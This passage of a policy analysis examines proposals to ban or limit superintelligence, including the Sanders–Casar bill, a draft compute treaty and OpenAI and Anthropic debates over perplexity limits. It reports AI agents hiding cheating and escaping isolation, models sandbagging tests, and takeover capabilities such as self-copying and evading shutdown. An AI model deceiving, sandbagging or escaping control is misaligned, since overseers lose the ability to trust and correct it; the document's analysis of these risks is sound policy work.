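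Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope. The list includes no head of a leading AI company, although three such heads had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023, which proposed no remedy. Signatures passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and later reached 71,390.

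Nobody has the job of deciding when the first condition is met. In Grace's survey, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, so many of them would have to change their minds before there was a consensus that superintelligence is safe. Polls can measure the second condition, though not always well. In the institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". This does not follow, because people who didn't support the status quo may have had no opinion or disliked it for other reasons.

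Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes a prohibition that scientists and the public could end, but not the Sanders–Casar bill, whose ban is permanent.

Sanders first tried a less direct approach in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed to stop data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. The first finding in Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that "leading experts and industry leaders have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Although this warning is about AI models, the bill's main duty falls on whoever is building the data centres. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against "existential risks", according to a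 forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*.

### The ban and its definition

Sanders and Casar announced the new bill on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning cannot have prompted it. The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and 23 September, when they published the text.

The first version appears in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement. It covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covered any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

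According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the later text is narrower in that a system now has to beat human cognitive performance, not just match it, and do so in most domains or tasks. It is also wider, because the second part now includes the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment. The extinction warning has therefore become part of the definition of a crime, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill made it a subject for the Department of Energy to study.

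Even the narrower version would cover systems well below the Future of Life Institute's threshold for superintelligence, which is significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill would ban a system that beat people in 55 percent of domains, for example, though the institute would not call it superintelligent.

Casar also said the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). These include the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026).

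The objection is serious if Casar described the bill correctly. Companies had already admitted in 2025 that they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons, and OpenAI's agents hid their cheating during the attack on Hugging Face. But the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan describes it, treats self-modification as a warning sign. If the other precursors are also only warning signs, the department could monitor a model with these traits without banning it.

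### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would immediately pause work on "advanced AI", which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to require testing and reporting. The threshold in SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is ten times as high. More than 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025, so the pause would affect many companies that are far from building superintelligence.

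The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This could take years, since the department would start from nothing. But a president who disliked the law could appoint lenient officials and end the pause quickly with weak rules. Under Trump, the quick end is more likely.

The pause would not stop all progress. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a company that stayed just below 10^25 operations could build a model in two years as capable as one that needs 8 × 10^25 operations today.

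After the pause, the department would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to have a charter, which amounts to a licence for the company itself. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle". These requirements would close much of the gap in Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires approval only at release.

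The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The power to have a superintelligence destroyed would help only if people still controlled it, or at least knew where all its copies were.

People who broke or evaded the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The British superintelligence bill would go further, with life imprisonment. Either prison sentence would probably deter an executive more than the $1 million fine in SB 53, which a company can treat as a business expense.

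The severe penalties also make the definition more important. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know what is illegal, and a defendant could argue that nobody knows how to count "most domains". The California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about SB 1047 would also apply, since a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. A company could commit the crime by training a model that turned out more capable than expected, unless prosecutors had to prove intent.

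### The definition applied to three imagined systems

The first system beats every expert in mathematics but is mediocre at everything else. It should be legal under both versions of the definition, because mathematics is only one domain. To confirm that, a regulator would need evidence that people still do better in other fields, such as law, medicine, planning and persuasion.

Whether the system is banned could still depend on how the department counts. Suppose it tests systems on 100 tasks. If 20 of them are mathematical, the system wins only those 20 and is legal. The same system would win most of the tasks and be banned if 60 were mathematical, perhaps because mathematical answers are easy to mark. Counting domains instead of tasks would help only if the department had decided whether algebra, geometry and statistics are one domain or three. If the final text keeps the earlier clause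 on easy modification, engineers would also have to check whether a little extra training made the system equally good at other subjects.

The second system does most office work as well as the people now paid to do it. It would probably be banned under the summary of 3 September, because it matches humans across a broad range of tasks, but it would be legal under the text of 23 September as long as it did not outperform them.

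To tell whether an AI system matches office workers or beats them, a regulator could give both the same assignments and have graders choose the better result without knowing who produced it. If the system won 54 percent of 200 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so its true win rate could be anywhere from 47 to 61 percent. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons. The regulator would also have to decide whether to compare the system with typical employees or with the best in the profession, and whether doing equally good work a hundred times faster counts as beating them.

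A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. The International AI Safety Report found that models have become better at telling tests from real use. A developer whose product was close to the limit would have a reason not to correct such behaviour, so the regulator would need access to the model's training records as well as its test scores.

Experts judge that the third system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but nobody has seen it try. The bill would still ban it, because the second part of the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it has done. This is sensible, since a ban that applied only after an attempt might come too late.

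No regulator can safely test the whole capability. Evaluators could instead ask the system for plans, have military and security specialists judge them, and then test the necessary skills separately in a sealed environment. RAND's conditions for an AI-caused extinction suggest some of these skills, including persuading people to help the system and keeping it running without them. The system would also need to be able to break into computers and copy itself.

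Combining the results would be much harder. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and the system succeeds at each in half of its tests. Its chance of completing all five is about 3 percent if the steps are independent, but close to 50 percent if the same conditions decide success at every step. The test results are consistent with both figures, and the phrase "sufficient capabilities" in the sponsors' summary sets no minimum chance of success.

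A prosecutor could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that the third system met the definition. The approval rule would be more useful, provided the department could block the release of any system that its developer had not shown to be safe. The department's power to withhold approval might therefore stop a greater number of dangerous systems than the criminal ban.

### Superintelligence built abroad

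The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what the prohibition in the 2025 Statement could look like in practice. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The institute considers superintelligence likely to cause extinction, so they have no motive to play down the value of a pause. Unlike Sanders and Casar, they base their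 argument on a probability, calling a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit the computation used in training, so that no one has to judge whether a finished system is superintelligent. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for the American pause, and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms could make these limits obsolete, the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

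Inspectors can count chips, so these rules would be far easier to enforce than a definition based on human performance, but they would also stop a great deal of harmless work. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and chose low limits for that reason.

### The sponsors' case and the employees who endorsed it

The sponsors originally based their case on the companies' own conduct. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the summer's escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and company leaders' admissions that they do not fully understand their technology. It gives no probability of extinction and mentions neither the 2023 sentence nor the 2025 Statement.

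The press release also quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders and Casar say that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That claim is too sweeping, since Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April. The promises also applied only until adequate safeguards were in place, so they support the bill's pause better than its permanent ban.

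After Coxon's resignation, Sanders cited warnings from him and other researchers, writing that even AI's developers admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". At the unveiling, the bill's target was described as technology that "could kill countless numbers of people" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders also compared the danger to the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic, events that humanity has survived.

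Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, a much higher estimate than the 5 or 10 percent typical of surveys. The endorsements show that some employees would accept a ban on their employers' main goal, but they don't show how many would.

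### The Data for Progress poll and the bill's prospects

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, reported on 9 September that 68 percent of the more than 1,300 likely voters it surveyed supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is just under 3 percentage points. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent among Republicans. The results came out a day after Coxon's post, so most respondents had probably answered before it appeared.

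Common Dreams says the question asked about a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligent programs, but it does not give the exact wording or say who paid for the poll. The 68 percent is hard to interpret because a voter who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both.

A poll that offered safety standards as an alternative found much less support for bans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 preferred required safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. When the only alternative was no regulation, a temporary ban won by 63 to 17 percent. The two polls are compatible if many voters would accept a ban over no regulation but would rather have strict rules.

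Sanders wanted the issue to feature in the midterm campaign. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. One candidate who did, William Lawrence, a Democrat running for the House in Michigan, said that "even a 5% chance" of disaster was too great. His examples of disaster were a biological weapon, AI-backed authoritarian rule and an attack on the economy by a rogue AI. They did not include extinction.

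The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce it under the new Democratic majority, they will still face opposition from Trump, who said the day before they unveiled the bill that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Some people who fear advanced AI also think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2023 had asked the Senate for an AI agency, could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposed the bill because its ban was permanent and unilateral. Sanders and Casar could probably win over such critics by replacing the permanent ban with one that ends once the two conditions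 in the 2025 Statement are met.

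## Arguments for and against regulating at the superintelligence stage

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence before anyone has built it. Some of its critics would rather regulate at the superintelligence stage, when such systems exist or are about to. That could mean passing a law now that applies only once a model is capable enough, or waiting until then to write one.

### Four positions on timing

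| Position | Supporters | When strict duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Bind today's frontier models | The legislatures that passed the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | When the law takes effect |
| Set rules now that start at a capability trigger | OpenAI in November 2026, as an agreement between companies | When a model reaches the trigger |
| Prohibit superintelligence in advance | Sanders, Casar, Alex Sobel, Scher and colleagues | Before anyone builds it |
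| Leave strict rules until superintelligence is close or present | Rishi Sunak in 2023 | After lawmakers have seen the danger |

OpenAI's earlier view combined two of these positions, supporting a capability trigger but leaving binding law for later. Days after Sam Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would "eventually" need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, restrict their use and require audits. They thought companies and open-source projects below that level should not need licences or audits. Until binding law was in place, they were content for companies to adopt parts of it voluntarily.

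Other people hold several of the four positions without contradiction. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, which would have bound developers within months, and also signed the 2025 Statement calling for a prohibition. The Trump administration holds none of the four. Basu summarised the terms of its accord with the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The case for aiming at superintelligence

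One argument for applying the strictest rules to superintelligence is that most extinction estimates concern systems far more capable than today's, and a rule does the most good when it applies to whatever causes the danger. On this view, supervising chatbots does little to prevent extinction. This argument assumes that developers can make a superintelligence safe without practising on weaker models. A company that had never admitted an outside evaluator or reported an escape would have to learn to do both on the most dangerous system it had built. It would probably also use its existing models to build that system, so a model that nobody would call superintelligent could cause people to lose control.

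Another reason to wait is that licences and audits delay useful products, and are wasteful if ordinary law can handle the harm those products do. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that holding them to the same standards as superintelligence would "water down the focus" on it. This was reasonable then, but has been harder to defend since the attack on Hugging Face. The argument still works against licensing every model, but not against inexpensive duties for a few rich companies, such as publishing a safety framework.

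Supporters of waiting also argue that legislators will have better evidence when superintelligence is closer, and will write better rules when they understand the technology better. Sunak gave this reason for not rushing to regulate in 2023.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to regulate AI face what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, they may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave them unprepared when the harm comes. The dilemma is especially severe for AI because models change within months, while research on their risks and possible safeguards takes longer.

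A simple calculation shows how the right choice depends on the price of the rule. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and one more year of research would settle whether anyone needs it. Waiting saves at most one year's cost of the rule, C. But there is a probability q that extinction becomes unavoidable during that year, and then waiting has thrown away a one-in-ten chance of saving lives worth L. Waiting can be worthwhile only if

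C > 0.1 × q × L

If L is $3.4 quadrillion, the earlier figure for the value of all American lives, a rule that costs $10 billion a year is worth delaying only if q is below about 1 in 34,000. A rule that costs $1 trillion a year, because it stops most frontier development, may be worth delaying if q is below 1 in 340. The 5 percent estimate from Grace's survey, about 1 in 1,950 a year, would justify adopting the cheaper rule immediately and studying the more expensive one for longer. At Hubinger's estimate, about 1 in 95 a year, neither rule would be worth delaying.

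The calculation assumes that the early rule works and that the year of research produces an answer. The second assumption is doubtful without regulation, because companies run most of the important tests and own the results. A government that wants better evidence may therefore have to require today's developers to at least report incidents and give evaluators access.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, described two partial solutions to the dilemma of whether to regulate early on limited evidence or wait for stronger evidence. Governments and companies can decide in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguard, or require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Both approaches base decisions on evidence without leaving lawmakers to start drafting a law once it arrives.

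### The case against waiting

Rules to prevent a permanent loss of control have to be in place before it happens, because nobody could correct a weak law afterwards. Scher and colleagues add that enforcement is easier before a dangerous model exists, because inspectors only have to watch large training runs. Once the model exists, they also have to watch the computers that could run a copy of it.

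A sceptic can correctly answer that irreversibility is no evidence of danger, since anyone can imagine a technology that ends the world. The argument from irreversibility therefore depends on the extinction estimates or on some other reason to expect a loss of control. It is also weaker if control fails in small ways first, as it did at Hugging Face, because legislators then have a chance to react.

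Rapid self-improvement could leave too little time to regulate at the superintelligence stage. If AI systems that do AI research can produce far more capable successors within months, and a legislature needs years to pass a law, a law begun at that stage will come too late. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress can accelerate so sharply, because research depends on slow experiments and on experience from real use. If experiments take up half of a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast. This is a good objection to a transformation within days or weeks, but a weaker reason for legislatures to wait, because they are too slow even for the present rate of progress.

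The AI Act shows how long regulation can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and could first enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, five years and four months later. A law proposed in January 2027 that took equally long would be enforceable in May 2032. Parliaments can act faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Britain's passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it. But a government can't train inspectors, develop reliable tests or set up secure access to a company's computers in a week, so one that plans to legislate in an emergency would need to do all of this beforehand.

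The last argument against waiting is that a company with a superintelligence might become too powerful to regulate. It might gain economic and military advantages that no rival could match, and governments find it hard to restrain organisations on which they depend. On this view, governments should impose duties while they still can. However, a government can cut off a data centre's electricity, and even the richest developer buys its chips from suppliers that governments can regulate. These powers help only if officials are willing to use them, and a president who relied on one company's model for national defence might not be, even if the law allowed it.

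### Resilience instead of limits on development

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against preparing for a superintelligence stage at all. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a system may be brilliant at planning and still control no money, machines or weapons unless people hand them over. If people keep that decision, they argue, familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes can keep AI under control.

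They conclude from these premises that governments should build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They recommend stronger defences against hacking and pandemics, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. These measures are useful whether or not superintelligence is near. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and because they leave everyone dependent on a few models whose flaws could do damage everywhere.

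Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders could eventually succeed, attackers may strike before the defences are ready. Companies might one day secure every power station against hacking, for example, but AI may be able to break in before they finish. More fundamentally, no society recovers from extinction. Resilience can reduce the chance that a disaster grows that large, but someone who expects an AI takeover needs a way to prevent the takeover itself.

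The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. The damage was limited and people repaired it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI's agents got around their isolation from one another, which is one of the ordinary controls that the argument for resilience depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that OpenAI isolated the agents badly and that better security would have been enough. This may be true of agents with today's abilities, but it is a bolder claim about systems that are better than their developers at finding security flaws.

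The two approaches overlap in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor's programme and most of the laws that apply to today's models include incident reports and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to licensing and bans.

### Objections to a ban and the draft treaty

A prohibition of superintelligence faces five main objections, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an answer to each.

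One objection to prohibiting superintelligence is that a fair criminal law needs a clear limit, and nobody agrees on how to measure superintelligence. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as what intelligence tests test. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected some 70 definitions, no two of them quite the same. Brock argues that nobody has even shown that intelligence is a quantity. If he is right, "far more intelligent than humans" has no exact meaning.

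The treaty's compute limits avoid this problem, much as drink-driving laws limit blood alcohol because the police cannot measure how dangerously someone is about to drive. But the limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the treaty's maximum of 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about five times the maximum. The treaty would let people keep using both models but not train another on that scale.

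The objection about rivals abroad is that a ban binds only those who accept it, so if others continue, it leaves superintelligence to the least cautious developer. Scher and colleagues largely agree, so they reject a pause by the United States alone. They think that even a pact between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless it also stopped everyone else. The coalition they propose would attract other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and press the rest with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, its members could disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

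Their answer depends on leaders believing that an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its enemies. A leader who expects to control superintelligence has a strong reason to race. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

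Verification is the third difficulty, since a state that cannot check its rival's behaviour has a reason to cheat. The treaty relies on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips:

1. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the few companies that can make them.
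3. Owners move any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a monitored facility.
4. Inspectors there check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they need physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do part of the job.

At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training requires approval. They would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is forbidden. A small group could therefore train a modest model in secret, but not one that large.

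This holds only while algorithms stay the same. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained at the limit after four years would match one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. To enforce the treaty's restrictions on AI research, governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

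This is the least convincing part of the plan, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The treaty also lets people keep using existing models, and a model good enough at AI research could discover better algorithms on permitted chips. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and say governments would then also have to control how people use models, with more invasive inspections. Their proposal dates from 2025, and each more capable model makes it more likely that this extra control will be needed.

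The fourth objection is that superintelligence might cure diseases and make people richer, so banning it would lead to more deaths. In 2023, OpenAI gave these benefits as its first reason for building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of benefits but try to limit it by exempting specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They would also lift the restrictions once certain conditions were met, which might include several years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. The objection is strongest against a permanent ban, because delaying the benefits is a smaller loss than giving them up. It still applies to the treaty, because Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades and many people alive today would die before it ended.

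Finally, a ban may give governments too much power. They would have to monitor chips, training runs and researchers, and could use the same surveillance against their critics. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Scher's group would also rather restrict research on algorithms now than let progress continue until ordinary home computers become dangerous and governments want to monitor those too.

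Their comparison is fair, but it doesn't remove the danger. The treaty's executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, so two governments would decide for everyone else how long the halt should last. Scher and colleagues recommend narrow powers and public reporting, which could reduce the risk of abuse.

### The Altman–Brockman proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the idea of a capability trigger in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow,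 but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a test environment. But as Constantin notes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal could not yet become a law because it has no trigger or penalty.

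Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next token in a huge collection of text. Its average error, or loss, is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

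OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict data, and he published OpenAI's own scores. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. He therefore argues that companies should commit to stopping at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

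Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as a trigger for regulation. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model with the same number of operations, perplexity falls but the compute figure stays the same. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural basis for limits, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, with a total error of 910. If one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses are 0.70 and 0.54. A common limit would stop the second company much earlier, even though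 its model predicts no better. Dividing the error by the number of characters would solve this if both companies used the same test text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has deeper objections to using loss as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in the approach. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

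Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so such a limit would have missed most of the company's progress between the two models.

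Companies could also game the measure. Kaplan thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. An outside evaluator could choose the test text, but might not detect that the developer had worsened the loss on purpose.

His third objection is that limiting only pretraining could make AI less safe, because it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

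Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki proposed limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than it seems. A rule that applied when a model crossed any one of several limits would be harder to evade than a single limit on loss. CAISI would face the same measurement problem if it set growth limits under the SAFE AI Act.

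### What governments have accepted

No government has agreed to a limit of this kind. The closest international text is the Paris Call, which six countries signed on 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

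The signatories of the Paris Call state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promise mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French Center for AI Safety complained that the text is too weak. The promises apply to today's models, so the Paris Call is closest in timing to the laws of California and New York, though it is not binding.

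Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. He can't oblige them to. The EU left two years between adopting the AI Act and enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. If countries met Guterres's deadline and then allowed the same interval, the framework would apply from late 2029, about a year before the end of the decade, the date in Jacob Coxon's warning.

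## How the cases compare and why law lags behind researchers' concern

None of the enacted laws in the table below mentions human extinction, and none requires a government's approval before a company releases a model. The proposals are much stricter. For the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, the penalty column shows how the government could stop a model instead of showing a fine.

| Measure | Where the warning appears | Harm defined | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
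|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Recital and Code cover loss of control | Systemic risk, with no minimum size | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Committee analyses and scientists' letters | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | No release at unreasonable risk | 10%, then 30%, of computing costs | Vetoed in 2024 |
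| California's SB 53 | Findings name loss of control | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | 10^26 FLOP; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 | Sponsors' articles | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Over $100 million in computing costs | No release at unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
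| New York's RAISE Act, final | One vague finding | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nowhere | Hacking | Classified NSA tests | None; testing is voluntary | None | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Main text | Loss of control, hostile use, threats to humanity's existence | 10^26 FLOP | Submit to government tests | At least $1 million a day | Pending |
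| FRONTIER Act, July version | A sponsor cites an escape from testing | Catastrophic risk | 10^26 FLOP, then spending on AI | Outside checks | Suspension of the model | Pending; since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Sponsors cite incidents and experts | Serious and immediate danger, for emergency orders | Internal use or release | Pass government tests | Blocked release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sponsor's newsletter | The most dangerous AI development | Release | Get approval | No release | Announced |
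| Sanders–Casar bill | Definition of the crime | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | 10^25 operations for the pause | Do not build superintelligence | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Pending |
| UK superintelligence bill | The campaign for it | AI that can defeat the state's defences | Precursors such as autonomous hacking | Do not build superintelligence | Life in prison; for companies, 10% of turnover or £18 million | Stalled |

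### Patterns and exceptions

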